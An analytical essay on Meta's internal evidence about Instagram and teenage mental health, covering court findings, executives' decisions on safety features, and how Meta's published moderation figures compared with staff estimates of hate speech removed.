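Some of the dispute was about presentation. Engadget's *Facebook publishes slides on how Instagram affects teen mental health* quotes a headline about one in five teenagers saying that Instagram makes them feel worse about themselves. Facebook objected that the figure was for British teenagers. Raychoudhury said that eight in ten American teenagers reported that Instagram made them feel better or no different, which leaves roughly one in five who felt worse. Raychoudhury also wrote that teenagers were about three times as likely to say Instagram made them feel better about their lives as to say it made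 them feel worse. The American numbers were 346 for better and 137 for worse, a ratio of about 2.5.

### What happened to young teenagers in a week

Instagram's researchers ran a much better survey in the summer of 2021, and the results are now public as a court exhibit, Instagram (2024). The survey covered 22 kinds of bad experience and went to a random sample of users, each of whom got five of the questions. One question was "Have you ever received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram?", and users could answer yes in the last seven days, yes but earlier, or no. People can report recent events more reliably than they can judge what caused their low mood.

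Arturo Béjar, the former engineering director, was a consultant to Instagram's well-being team at the time. In *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (2023), he told a Senate subcommittee that 13% of users aged 13 to 15 had reported receiving unwanted sexual advances in the previous week. The researchers' first figure was 24.4%, which they later corrected.

Béjar also gave early figures of 21.8% for being bullied and 39.4% for feeling worse about oneself because of other people's posts, which were probably too high as well. In the court exhibit, 14.4% of boys and 8.6% of girls aged 13 to 15 had been bullied in the past week, and 14.6% of boys and 27.4% of girls had felt worse about themselves because of others' posts. Critics who quote the early figures are exaggerating a finding that is already serious, since the 13% who received unwanted advances are about one young teenager in eight in a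 single week. Across all ages, 93.8% of the unwanted advances came from strangers.

Nearly one in five users aged 13 to 15 also reported seeing nudity or sexual images they didn't want to see, apparently in the same survey. Claims Journal (2026) reports that Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, called self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic" when lawyers questioned him about such results. His criticism is partly fair, because a third of the respondents dropped out before the question about their age, and people with complaints may be more likely to answer a survey. But respondents who reported a problem had more questions to answer before the one about age, so dropouts could have made the figures for young teenagers too low. Either problem seems unlikely to produce a figure like 13% if unwanted advances were rare. Facebook had also relied on self-reports when it claimed that Instagram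 helped sad and lonely girls.

Another of Béjar's figures needs more care. He told Meta's leaders that 51% of users had a bad experience every week, that 1% of those people reported it, and that 2% of the reports got the content removed. For every 10,000 users, that means:

5,100 with a bad experience → 51 reports → about 1 removal

But the 22 experiences included the app crashing, seeing too many ads and having too few people see one's posts. The 51% therefore does not measure abuse, and some of the experiences, such as crashes, gave Meta no reason to remove a post.

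### Signs of problematic use

Later documents came out in the New Mexico case, including an August 2022 presentation called "Late Night Use". It reported that 18.3% of the teenagers who used Instagram in a week showed behaviour associated with problematic use, meaning use that a person finds hard to control and that interferes with sleep, school or relationships. It also found that 7.4% were on the app when they would probably otherwise have been asleep. If the 18.3% figure applied to the roughly 195,000 teenagers in New Mexico who used Instagram each month in early 2024, about 36,000 of them would have shown behaviour associated with problematic use.

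These figures cover one week of behaviour associated with a problem, which isn't enough to diagnose one. They also can't show whether Instagram caused the problem, since a teenager who already sleeps badly may pick up a phone at two in the morning for lack of anything else to do. But Meta's own staff had chosen these patterns as signs of trouble, and nearly one in five teenagers showed them.

Other documents concern what staff understood about teenagers. A May 2020 presentation drew on nearly 80 of the company's own product studies and on research into adolescent development. It said that the part of the brain responsible for judgment and planning is unfinished in teenagers, and that the pull of emotion, novelty and reward makes them "very vulnerable". It also called approval and acceptance "huge rewards for teens", listed the likes, comments and notifications that keep them coming back,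 and included a diagram in which fewer notifications led to fewer visits and less time spent. This is good evidence that some staff understood why teenagers might struggle to stop and which features drew them back, though it doesn't measure harm.

Another presentation, from June 2023, reported that the youngest users were the most likely to feel that the app interfered with their lives, and that teenagers had "worse integrity experiences than adults". Similarly, in the 2021 survey, users aged 13 to 15 had the highest rates for 8 of the 22 bad experiences, and no other age group ranked highest for as many.

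Nobody outside Meta knows how representative the public documents are. *Mountains of Evidence*, published by After Babel, announces a catalogue of 31 internal studies that became public through leaks and lawsuits. Sattizahn (2025), a former Meta researcher, told the Senate that Meta's lawyers reviewed sensitive research at every stage and ruled out whole studies because it would be "risky" for the company to have the data. This is one person's account, but if it is right, the studies that would have produced the worst results may never have been done.

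### Surveys, correlations and experiments

A survey like the one from 2021 can establish that a stranger propositioned a fourteen-year-old on Instagram. The advance is itself the harm, so researchers don't need to prove that it led to depression. Claims that social media causes depression or anxiety need other methods, because some teenagers would have had these problems without it.

The simplest studies look for a correlation, meaning that two things tend to occur together. Reuters' *Instagram shows more ‘eating disorder adjacent’ content to vulnerable teens* (2025) describes an internal study of this kind. Teenagers who said that Instagram regularly made them feel bad about their bodies saw significantly more posts featuring disordered eating or harsh judgments of body types than other teenagers did. The posts may have made them feel worse, or teenagers who already worried about their bodies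 may have lingered on such posts, leading the ranking model to show them more. Even in the second case, Meta would have a reason to act, because its system would be showing the most of this material to the people least able to cope with it.

Studies that follow the same people over time can show whether heavy use comes before the distress or after it. But they can't rule out a third cause, such as trouble at home that first keeps a teenager online and later makes them depressed.

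Experiments deal with this by assigning people to groups at random, so trouble at home should be about equally common in each group. In a deactivation experiment, researchers ask one group to stop using an app and compare its mood with that of a group that carries on. But participants know whether they have quit, and may report the improvement they expect. A teenager who quits alone also loses touch with friends who are still on the app, so the result may differ from what would happen if everyone quit together. The Jakarta Post's *Meta shut down internal research into mental health effects of Facebook, Instagram* (2025) reports that Meta began such a study and stopped it. Meta says the method was flawed, while plaintiffs say the company wanted to bury the result.

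The 2021 survey also included an experiment of a different kind. Instagram had withheld recent changes to the app from some users, and the researchers compared their answers with everyone else's. Users with the changes were less likely to report disturbing violence or trouble posting, but more likely to worry about their data. The researchers found no other significant differences, so any effect of the work Instagram's teams had done on other problems in those months was too small for the survey to detect.

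### What outside scientists have found

In December 2023, a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, concluded that published research did not support the claim that social media changes adolescent health across the population. The National Academies' *Highlights for Social Media and Adolescent Health* (2023) attributes this to a lack of robust evidence and adds that social media affects people differently. Meta's defenders can fairly cite this against claims that the science was settled. But the committee did not conclude that social media is safe, and it proposed steps to protect young people while research continued.

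The evidence is weak partly because nearly every teenager uses social media. The committee's full report, the National Academies' *Social Media and Adolescent Health* (2024), compares this to smoking. If everybody smoked, smoking couldn't explain much about who gets lung cancer, because researchers would have no non-smokers for comparison. Studies of teenagers mostly have to compare heavy users of social media with lighter ones.

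Sceptics often mention a 2019 study of more than 350,000 adolescents, in which digital technology use explained just 0.4% of the variation in well-being. Platformer's *What a big study of teens says about social media* points out that this was about as much as eating potatoes explained. The number makes any harm sound trivial, but a small share of the variation can go with a substantial difference in risk. Suppose that half of all teenagers are heavy users, and that 41% of heavy users have symptoms of depression against 30% of light users. Heavy users would then be over a third more likely to have symptoms, yet heavy use would explain only about 1.3% of the variation. (These numbers are invented, and the 2019 study covered far more than social media.)

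*Social media is harming adolescents* (Haidt and Rausch, 2026) makes the fullest recent case for harm. Jonathan Haidt, a psychologist at New York University, is the best-known advocate of keeping children off social media. He and Zach Rausch organised the research into seven lines of evidence, as if for a civil trial. Three concern direct harm to adolescents, and the other four concern anxiety and depression, including evidence that cutting down on social media improves mental health. Haidt and Rausch conclude that the harm is large enough to show up across the population.

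Other researchers read the evidence differently, and the two camps disagree on how to combine the studies. The Anxious Generation's *Tech and Society Lab at NYU* lists a 2025 commentary by Rausch and Haidt on why one meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of many studies, "should not be used to inform debates" on the subject. The title of a consensus statement from the same year, which Haidt and Rausch co-wrote, refers only to "potential negative impacts".

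Platformer suggests that the camps are partly addressing different questions. One is whether social media has made teenagers as a group more depressed, and the other is whether it is a safe product for them. A product could seriously harm a small minority and hardly change the average, particularly if it helps some of the others. Meta's survey of sexual advances bears directly on safety and is fairly strong evidence of a problem. The evidence on depression and anxiety makes some harm likely, especially among heavy or already vulnerable users, but doesn't show how much.

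### The clash of experts in New Mexico

In August 2026 the judge in New Mexico had to decide whether Meta's platforms had contributed to a mental health crisis among the state's young people. The most precise estimate came from Zachary Ward, an expert in decision science and health who testified for the state. Ward used a 2023 survey of New Mexico's pupils, along with published research, to estimate what would have happened without social media:

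attributable share = (actual cases − cases expected without social media) ÷ actual cases

Ward estimated that 21% of New Mexico's 11- to 17-year-olds with at least one mental health concern would not have had one without social media. This was 1 in 10 of all young people that age. The two figures imply that nearly half of the state's 11- to 17-year-olds had at least one concern, so the category must be broad. Ward's estimates for particular problems included 26% for symptoms of depression, 20% for symptoms of anxiety and 40% for disordered eating among middle-school pupils.

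The second term of the formula is hard to estimate because nobody can observe New Mexico without social media. Ward adjusted only for other possible causes that the survey had recorded. A survey from a single year also can't show by itself whether the heavy use or the distress came first. The 21% is for all social media, not just Meta's platforms. In a 2024 survey cited in the judgment, 50% of American teenagers used Instagram every day and 20% used Facebook, compared with 73% for YouTube and 57% for TikTok.

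Jean Twenge, another of the state's experts, testified that most long-term studies find that social media use leads to depression, and that people who cut down or quit in experiments become less lonely and depressed. Kimothi Cain, a child psychiatrist, found that social media played a significant role in the conditions of about 30% of the children treated at her clinic. Three of Meta's experts, Laurence Steinberg, Randy Auerbach and Michael Baiocchi, replied that studies do not definitively establish that social media causes mental health harms. A fourth, Justin McCrary, criticised Ward's calculations.

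New Mexico's First Judicial District Court sided with the state. The judge found McCrary's presentation of the data incomplete and Ward's analysis more thorough. He thought the other three had applied too restrictive a test, and preferred to weigh the studies together with Meta's documents and reports from doctors and schools. This is a reasonable way to decide a case because each kind of evidence can make up for weaknesses in another. It works less well if they share a weakness, and a doctor who sees distressed teenagers using Instagram can't observe how they would have been without it.

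Some of the judge's reasoning is weaker. He noted that Steinberg, Auerbach and Baiocchi don't regularly treat patients, but assessing a statistical study doesn't require treating patients, and Ward's own field is decision science. The top 1% of New Mexico's teenagers on Facebook spent nearly five hours a day there, which the judge took as confirmation of problematic use, but hours alone don't show that someone has lost control of their use.

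The ruling doesn't depend on the 21%. The judge wrote that even without such percentages, more anxiety, depression and lost sleep were the "highly probable result" of designing for engagement. The legal test of causation also required Meta's conduct to be a significant link to the harm, but it could be one cause among several. The judge could therefore be right even if Meta's three experts are right that the studies are not definitive. A judge who thought it 60% likely that Instagram had made teenagers' depression worse could find that it had, because the usual civil standard is "more likely than not", though a scientist with the same estimate would call the question open.

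## What Meta's leaders did when staff reported harm

Meta's researchers could recommend a change to Instagram or Facebook but couldn't order one. Other teams estimated how much the change would reduce use or advertising, and executives decided whether to make it. Court filings show how several proposals went through these steps. In most cases, executives refused the proposal, delayed it for years or approved a weaker version.

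Meta's opponents wrote the two most detailed accounts. One is a complaint by the Commonwealth of Massachusetts (2023). The other is Lieff Cabraser's *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief for school districts suing Meta. It quotes hundreds of internal documents and pieces of sworn testimony. Meta spokesman Andy Stone replied that the districts relied on "cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions" (Carrier Management, 2025).

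### Filters that imitate cosmetic surgery

Instagram offers filters that alter people's faces in photos and videos. In October 2019, Meta temporarily banned those that imitate cosmetic surgery while it consulted outside experts. The next month, Margaret Gould Stewart, Meta's vice president of product design, asked senior colleagues to support a lasting ban. According to Massachusetts, they all agreed until Andrew Bosworth, later the chief technology officer, wrote that Zuckerberg might want to review the decision first. Zuckerberg had questioned whether the filters did real harm.

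Staff prepared a briefing for a meeting with Zuckerberg on 2 April 2020. They had consulted 21 independent experts, who were generally concerned about the filters, especially for young people, women and anyone with a history of mental illness. The day before the meeting, it was cancelled and Zuckerberg rejected the ban on the filters by email. He wrote that there was clear demand for them and that he had seen no data showing harm. He agreed only that Instagram would not promote them in its gallery of effects. Stewart replied that she would support the decision but thought it was wrong given the risks.

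Staff had warned that a ban might send people to competitors, though the filings give no estimate of how many. Fortune (2023) reported that more than 30 states later cited the veto in their own lawsuit.

Massachusetts calls Zuckerberg's remark about data false. But staff had mainly given him expert opinion and a summary of academic research, which could not show what these filters did to Instagram's users. He could fairly have called this evidence weak. He could also have kept the temporary ban while researchers tested the filters, but he lifted it. Because he made the decision himself and put his reasons in writing, this case supports the version of the argument from the record that relies on Meta's leaders better than most cases do.

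### Hiding like counts

In 2019 Instagram began testing hiding how many likes other people's posts had. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, presented the idea on television as a way to reduce social comparison. Staff called it Project Daisy and tried two forms. One hid the counts on everyone else's posts, and the other left them visible on the most popular accounts. Both made people less likely to compare themselves unfavourably with others, and the first worked better.

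The school districts' brief cites an internal estimate that Project Daisy reduced advertising revenue by 1% and time spent by 0.29%. Zuckerberg reviewed the project in February 2020 and saw some appeal in not counting likes, but he wasn't convinced that a full launch would do good. Researchers recommended launching it anyway that October. Meta cut the team's funding in late 2020, and in May 2021 it released the feature as a setting that people had to find and turn on.

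An internal document from August 2021 shows how much the default mattered:

| Default | Share of people with like counts hidden |
|---|---|
| Counts visible unless the user hides them | 0.72% |
| Counts hidden unless the user brings them back | 35% |

Hiding the counts by default would have reached nearly 50 times as many people. Meta could cite the same figures in its defense, because about two-thirds of the people who started with hidden counts turned them back on.

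Meta told the public that Project Daisy had been less effective than it hoped. Internally, staff called it one of the clearest things Meta could do for well-being on Instagram. Both statements could be true if the benefit was real but small. The filings describe the improvement as statistically significant, meaning chance alone is unlikely to explain it, but they don't give its size.

The team behind Take a Break, a reminder to stop scrolling, wanted to test a version that was on by default for new teenage users. Leaders saw launching such a feature as a "one-way door", because removing it later would look bad, so the team never ran the test. Meta released the reminder as an optional setting in 2021 and announced that over 90% of teenagers who set it had kept it on. Lieff Cabraser puts its adoption at 0.45%, so the 90% figure applied to a very small group.

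Meta has since changed two of these decisions under legal pressure. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Meta agreed, without admitting wrongdoing, to hide like counts for teenagers by default and to bar certain cosmetic-procedure filters.

### Private accounts for teenagers

Meta took about five years to make all teenagers' Instagram accounts private by default after a researcher recommended it. Only approved followers can see what the owner of a private account posts. The dates and figures below come from the school districts' brief.

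| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| August 2018 | Guy Rosen, a senior executive, writes to Mosseri that "all the bad stuff" begins when strangers find and message girls |
| Autumn 2019 | After interviews with users, a researcher recommends making all teenagers' accounts private by default |
| April 2020 | Leaders decide against it. The growth team, whose job is to increase use, has forecast a loss of 1.5 million monthly teenage users a year |
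| August 2020 | The policy, legal, communications, privacy and well-being teams recommend launching. The growth team objects, forecasting 2.2% fewer daily teenage users after five years, and Meta doesn't launch |
| 2021 | Meta restricts messages from adults to teenagers who don't follow them. New users under 16 see a sign-up screen with "private" already selected |
| Late 2024 | Private accounts become the default for all teenagers, including existing users, as part of Teen Accounts |

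In April 2020 leaders asked the researchers for a story that would frame "our decision that we've already made" as a choice between safety and value. The researchers then wrote an internal note in favour of the existing settings, arguing that new users make good connections with strangers. Anyone who read only that note would have thought the safety staff agreed with the decision.

Meta estimated that private defaults would prevent 5.4 million unwanted interactions a day in Instagram's direct messages. Its delay in adopting them is well documented. The districts' lawyers multiplied the daily figure by 365 and blamed a year's delay for 1.9 billion unwanted interactions "between adults and minors". But when their brief first gives the daily figure, it doesn't say that all of the unwanted messages came from adults, so some could have been spam or insults from classmates.

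The 2021 changes and Teen Accounts are the best examples of Meta accepting lower usage. One employee called the 2021 changes' effect on growth shockingly large. Another thought Meta had made them to please regulators who might otherwise block a planned Instagram for children under 13, and saw no safety benefit. When Meta launched Teen Accounts, dozens of states were already suing it. Mosseri said in October 2025 that safe defaults matter because parents are busy. Meta's researchers had made much the same point about teenagers in 2019, when they warned that few users would find the safety settings.

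Neither change protected everyone it was meant to. In February 2022 Meta found that half of the message requests to teenagers still came from adults, partly because the block didn't cover senders whose age Meta didn't know. Internal estimates also suggested that at least 30% to 40% of teenagers had registered as adults, so a default for teenagers wouldn't protect them unless Meta worked out their real age.

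### Requests for staff, and Béjar's message

In April 2019 David Ginsberg, a vice president, asked Zuckerberg for more engineers to work on problematic use. He wrote that there was growing evidence that the company's platforms had a negative effect on the average person's well-being. Susan Li, who later became chief financial officer, replied that the leadership team had declined to fund the work.

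Nick Clegg, then in charge of global affairs, tried again in August 2021. He told Zuckerberg that work on well-being was understaffed and fragmented, and that Meta was not on track to succeed on problematic use, bullying, or suicide and self-injury. According to Massachusetts, Zuckerberg had not answered by November, when Clegg wrote again. Clegg's team reduced the request, and Li replied that staffing was too constrained.

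That autumn, Emily Dalton Smith, a product executive, said Meta had made a lot of progress on research but little on getting it into products. To Meta's credit, it was paying for research into harm, but new well-being work got no extra funding for 2022.

A refused request doesn't show that total spending was low, since executives at any large company turn down many teams. Judging the refusals fairly would require knowing how many engineers already worked on well-being and what other teams got that year. But Clegg was a senior executive, and he told Zuckerberg directly that existing efforts were failing.

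Arturo Béjar, then a consultant to Instagram, wrote to Zuckerberg, Mosseri and two other senior executives in October 2021. He attached the survey in which many young teenagers reported bullying and unwanted sexual advances. He proposed that Meta's public reports focus less on prevalence, its estimate of the share of content views that go to rule-breaking content, and more on what users said had happened to them.

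Zuckerberg didn't reply, according to the complaint, and Meta kept prevalence as its main public measure. A well-informed insider had sent him evidence that the published figures left out a lot. His silence doesn't show that he knew they were false, because a low prevalence figure and a high survey figure can both be accurate when a small share of views reaches many people.

### The stopped study of people who left Facebook

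In late 2019 Meta planned an experiment, code-named Project Mercury, with the survey company Nielsen. A random group would give up Facebook and Instagram for a month, and the researchers would use surveys and records of what people did on their phones. They considered the design much better than those of earlier outside studies.

In Meta's pilot tests in 2020, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta then ended the project before running the full study. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) reports that Meta internally cited the "existing media narrative", meaning that bad press had led participants to expect to feel better without Facebook. Analytics Insight's *School Districts Accuse Meta of Suppressing Study* reports that Meta says publicly that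 the methodology fell short of its standards.

Expectations can distort any deactivation experiment, so Meta's objection has some merit, but the researchers must have known this when they designed the study. Some of Meta's staff weren't persuaded by the objection. Clegg asked whether the company could really blame the whole effect on media coverage, and another employee wrote that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. If Meta thought the answers were biased, it could have looked at sleep or activity on people's phones as well as their reported moods.

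The pilot is weaker evidence of harm than the phrase "causal evidence" suggests. It lasted a week, relied on self-reports, and tested quitting Facebook, whereas most concern about teenagers involves Instagram. The filing gives neither the number of participants nor the size of the improvement. The decision to end the study is better evidence about Meta's management, because the company stopped investigating when its best-designed study began to produce unwelcome results.

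The districts also accuse Meta of lying to Congress. In December 2020 senators asked Meta whether it could determine if heavier use by teenage girls was correlated with more signs of depression, and it answered "No". That answer may have been literally true, because the pilot, as the districts describe it, wasn't about teenage girls and didn't measure that correlation. But Meta left out the pilot, an experiment on depression it had run months earlier.

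### Seventeen strikes

Vaishnavi Jayakumar, who became Instagram's head of safety and well-being in 2020, testified that Meta didn't suspend an account for breaking its rules on prostitution and sexual solicitation until the 17th violation. An internal document also records a "17x" limit for accounts involved in the "trafficking of humans for sex".

Jayakumar's wording also covers adults who advertise sexual services alone and by choice, so the claim that Meta knowingly tolerated 16 acts of trafficking goes beyond her testimony. Still, she called the limit very high by industry standards, and the internal document describes the area as severely short of resources. According to Carrier Management, Stone replied that Meta's current policy is to remove accounts as soon as someone flags them for sex trafficking, which doesn't contradict Jayakumar's account of the earlier policy.

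The filings don't identify who set the limit or claim that a lower one would have reduced engagement. The more likely obstacle to lowering it was the work of reviewing cases. Jayakumar faced the same obstacle after she learned that Instagram had no specific option for reporting child sexual abuse material. She raised this several times, and colleagues told her that the option would take too much work to build and would bring in more reports for Meta to review.

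### Revenue from scam advertisements

In November 2025 Reuters reported on internal documents about a more direct conflict between safety and income. In late 2024 Meta projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. It banned an advertiser only if its systems were at least 95% certain of fraud. Suspicious advertisers below that threshold were charged higher prices, which were supposed to discourage them but also brought in money whenever they paid.

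One document from early 2025 said that the team vetting suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost more than 0.15% of total revenue. If that limit and the 10% estimate were both right, the team could have given up only a small part of the income from prohibited advertisements:

0.15% ÷ 10% = 1.5% of that income

Stone called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it also counted many legitimate advertisements, and said the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and wasn't a hard limit. The documents also included plans to reduce the estimated 10% share of revenue to 7.3% by the end of 2025. Some caution about bans is reasonable, since a lower threshold would shut out more honest businesses. But a limit based on lost revenue protects Meta's income, whether or not it also protects honest advertisers. If Reuters described the limit correctly, it is the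 clearest support in the record for the incentives version of the argument.

### Whether leaks led Meta to study harm less

Some staff worried about leaks before Frances Haugen's disclosures in 2021. During Project Mercury, one employee asked whether keeping bad results private would make Meta look like the tobacco companies if the results came out. The project ended about a year before Haugen's disclosures, so they can't be the reason Meta stopped it.

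When the documents appeared, Meta published comments on the slides that played down its researchers' conclusions, which angered several of them. One wrote that the company was "throwing us under the bus", and another later testified that the comments made careful work sound like guessing. Scientists who expect this treatment have a reason to choose safer subjects or write vaguer reports.

In September 2025, former Meta researcher Jason Sattizahn and other current and former employees told Congress that Meta had tightened its rules for research on sensitive subjects, including children, soon after Haugen's leak. They said lawyers had screened studies and advised researchers on how to avoid creating damaging records. Sattizahn described an interview in Germany in which a teenager said adults in virtual reality had sexually propositioned his brother, who was under ten. Sattizahn said a manager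 had ordered the team to delete the recording and the written notes.

Meta replied that the employees had used a few examples to create a false story, and that privacy law requires it to delete data collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent. It also said that it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety, in its virtual reality division since the start of 2022. Those approvals are fair evidence that research had not stopped, but they don't address the complaint that lawyers were deciding what researchers could ask and write down.

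Meta also continued to study teenagers on its main apps. In 2022 it surveyed more than 1,000 mental health clinicians. In 2023 it surveyed 30,000 teenagers and 30,000 adults in 12 countries. That year it also began following 4,000 American teenagers through a school year, after senior leaders had resolved a legal dispute about the study. In a message about the school-year study, someone objected to giving it a catchy acronym because that would make it sound more interesting if it leaked. So there is good evidence that leaks made Meta more guarded about research, but it is unclear whether Meta did less of it, because nobody outside the company knows which studies staff proposed and lawyers turned down.

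Meta had also published selectively before the leak. A 2018 survey of 20,000 American Facebook users found severe problematic use in 3.1% of them and mild problematic use in another 55%. Zuckerberg received both figures, but Meta published only the 3.1% and called it an upper bound. A larger international survey in 2019, with revised questions, produced a figure of 12.5%, which Meta did not publish.

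### How far these cases can be trusted as a sample

On like counts and private accounts, staff who worked on safety or well-being found a remedy, other staff estimated how much usage or revenue Meta would lose, and that estimate weighed heavily in Meta's decision. Meta often released the remedy only as an option, which under 1% of people used. This let it announce a safety feature without losing much engagement. The refused requests for staff and the limit on strikes fit a simpler explanation, which is that Meta didn't want to pay for enough people.

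Lawyers chose most of these documents to win lawsuits. The districts were arguing that their case should go to trial, so they had no reason to include proposals that Meta had quickly accepted. Many of their quotations are single lines from employees' chats, and an angry message may be wrong about why an executive did something. In June 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused to rule for Meta without a trial in the states' case (*Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2026). That ruling means the dispute needs a trial, not that the allegations are true. New Mexico's First Judicial District Court did find that Meta knowingly designed its platforms for engagement in ways that harm teenagers, but that finding is about what the company knew and doesn't establish which executive made which decision.

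The lawyers' choice of what to include affects some conclusions more than others. Zuckerberg's email about the filters would mean the same thing even if Meta had accepted a hundred other proposals that year. But a claim that Meta usually put growth ahead of safety depends on the proposals the lawyers left out. To test that claim, researchers would need a list of every safety change staff proposed, with its forecast cost and what executives decided. Only Meta has the records to compile that list.

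## What Meta said its AI moderation caught, and what its staff estimated

Meta keeps most records of its safety decisions private, but it has published figures on its moderation since May 2018. Zuckerberg cited one of them to the US Senate in October 2020, saying that Facebook had itself identified about 94% of the hate speech it took down. In March 2021, some of his staff estimated that the company's automated systems were removing posts that accounted for only 3% to 5% of the views of hate speech.

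Both numbers could be right, because they measure different things. Meta's public figures were probably accurate as Meta defined them. But no one could work out from the figure Zuckerberg cited how much hate speech the software had missed.

### How software decides what to remove

A classifier gives each post a score, which is roughly the probability that the post breaks a rule. People at Meta then choose what happens at each score. Guy Rosen (2021) describes the options for hate speech in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*. At the time, he was in charge of "integrity", Meta's name for its teams and systems that reduce harmful content and behaviour.

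1. If the score is above a high threshold, the software removes the post.
2. If the score is lower but still suspicious, the software can show the post to fewer people, known as demotion, or send it to a human reviewer.
3. Otherwise the post stays up, unless a user reports it and Meta then removes it.

Suppose 1,000 of the posts on a platform are hateful. The invented numbers below illustrate what happens as the company lowers the threshold for automatic removal.

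| Score needed for removal | Hateful posts removed | Harmless posts removed | Share of removals that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40 | 2 | 5% |
| 80% | 300 | 60 | 17% |
| 50% | 700 | 260 | 27% |

At the strictest setting, the software makes almost no mistakes but misses nearly all the hatred. At the loosest, it catches most of the hatred but wrongly silences 260 people. Rosen pointed out that these would include people describing or condemning abuse they had received, since they often repeat it. Meta therefore had a decent reason for a high threshold. But the trade-off doesn't excuse poor software, because a better classifier would catch more hatred and make fewer mistakes.

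Demotion is a compromise for uncertain cases, but Facebook did not punish accounts when it demoted their posts without removing them, according to Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*, which summarizes the *Wall Street Journal*'s reporting on internal documents.

### Three ways to measure the result

Meta could describe the performance of this system with any of three measures:

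proactive rate = items Meta acted on before users reported them ÷ all items Meta acted on

prevalence = estimated views of rule-breaking content ÷ estimated views of all content

share removed = rule-breaking posts that Meta removed ÷ all rule-breaking posts

At the strictest setting in the table, the software removes 40 of the 1,000 hateful posts. Suppose user reports lead to the removal of 2 more.

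proactive rate = 40 ÷ 42 ≈ 95%

share removed = 42 ÷ 1,000 = 4.2%

The other 958 hateful posts don't affect the proactive rate, which would still be 95% if there were 10,000 of them. Prevalence depends on how often people saw the posts. If hateful posts received 50,000 of the platform's 100 million views, prevalence would be 0.05%.

The proactive rate can also fall when moderation improves and rise when it gets worse. If the platform improved its reporting system and users' reports led to 10 removals instead of 2, the proactive rate would fall to 80% while the share removed rose to 5%. Meta's *Proactive rate*, the company's explanation of the measure, acknowledges that better user reporting might lower it. According to Fox Business, Facebook in 2019 cut the time reviewers spent on users' complaints about hate speech and made other changes that reduced the number of complaints, which inflated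 the software's apparent success.

Meta's *Sharing results* lists the five measures in its enforcement reports, and the share of rule-breaking content that Meta removes isn't one of them. That share is harder to calculate than the proactive rate because Meta has to estimate what it missed. But Meta already pays people to label a random sample of viewed content to estimate prevalence, and it could check how much of the rule-breaking content in that sample it later removed.

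### The public figures and the internal estimates

| Date | Source of the figure | Figure | What it is a percentage of |
|---|---|---|---|
| When reporting began | Facebook's public report | 23.6% | Hate speech that Facebook removed |
| Mid-2019 | A senior engineer's internal note | 2% | Views of hate speech |
| October 2020 | Zuckerberg, to the Senate | About 94% | Hate speech that Facebook removed |
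| March 2021 | An internal team | 3% to 5% | Views of hate speech |
| October 2021 | Rosen, in public | Over 97% | Hate speech that Facebook removed |

Facebook promoted the proactive rate from the start. In May 2018, Alex Schultz, the head of analytics, wrote in *How Do We Measure Our Efforts to Keep Bad Content off Facebook?* that artificial intelligence could get bad content off Facebook before anyone reported it, and that improving the proactive rate was critical. He also wrote that the company cared most about how often people saw such content, which supports Rosen's later claim that Meta had consistently treated prevalence as more important. But Facebook didn't publish a prevalence figure for hate speech until November 2020, so for two and a half years the public had to judge its progress in that area largely by the proactive rate.

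Zuckerberg told senators that Facebook had gone from proactively taking down about 20% of "the hate speech on the service" to identifying about 94% of what "we ended up taking down". Only the second description of the measure is correct. A senator who missed the change of wording could have concluded that Facebook used to catch a fifth of all hate speech and now caught nearly all of it. Zuckerberg was speaking aloud and may have misspoken.

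The engineer who wrote the 2019 note estimated that automated systems removed posts accounting for 2% of views of hate speech that broke Facebook's rules. He thought it would be very hard to get beyond 10% to 20% in the short to medium term without a major change of strategy. The March 2021 team reached its 3% to 5% estimate separately, and put the figure for violence and incitement at 0.6%. CNN (2021) says such figures were low because there was too much content for human reviewers and algorithms struggled with posts whose meaning depended on context.

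Critics tend to leave out the limits of these estimates. The staff counted views, so it isn't quite right to say that Facebook removed 3% to 5% of hateful posts. If software deletes a post before anyone sees it, an estimate based on actual views would not count that deletion. The estimates also left out demotion. The 2021 document, as quoted in CBS News' *Whistleblower*, reads "may action as little as 3-5% of hate", which sounds like the low end of an uncertain range.

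Even so, two groups of staff reached similar results almost two years apart. Rosen complained that people were using leaked data to create a false narrative, but he didn't offer a different estimate of the share removed. Frances Haugen told CBS News that Facebook was lying about its progress, and she filed disclosures with the SEC that alleged misstatements to investors (Hendrix, 2021, *Facebook Whistleblower Files Disclosures with SEC*). It is fair to call the proactive rate misleading as a measure of how much hate speech the software caught, but "lying" is too strong because Facebook defined the rate openly.

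### Meta's case for prevalence

Rosen conceded in October 2021 that the proactive rate doesn't show what Facebook misses, and asked people to look at prevalence instead. Hate speech then made up about 0.05% of content views, or 5 in every 10,000, down almost 50% from three quarters earlier.

The basic argument for prevalence is good. Facebook (2019) compared it to measuring the concentration of a pollutant in the air, since a post does its harm by being seen. Prevalence gives more weight to a post with a million views than to one with ten, and it includes posts that Facebook removed too late or never noticed. Other companies also use the measure, and Pinterest's *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) defines it in nearly the same way.

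Prevalence also reflects the effect of demotion. If automatic removals covered only 3% to 5% of hateful views, they probably can't explain most of a 50% fall in prevalence. Rosen (2021), in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Third Quarter 2021*, credited changes to the News Feed as well as better technology. So Meta was right that the share removed doesn't measure everything it did about hate speech.

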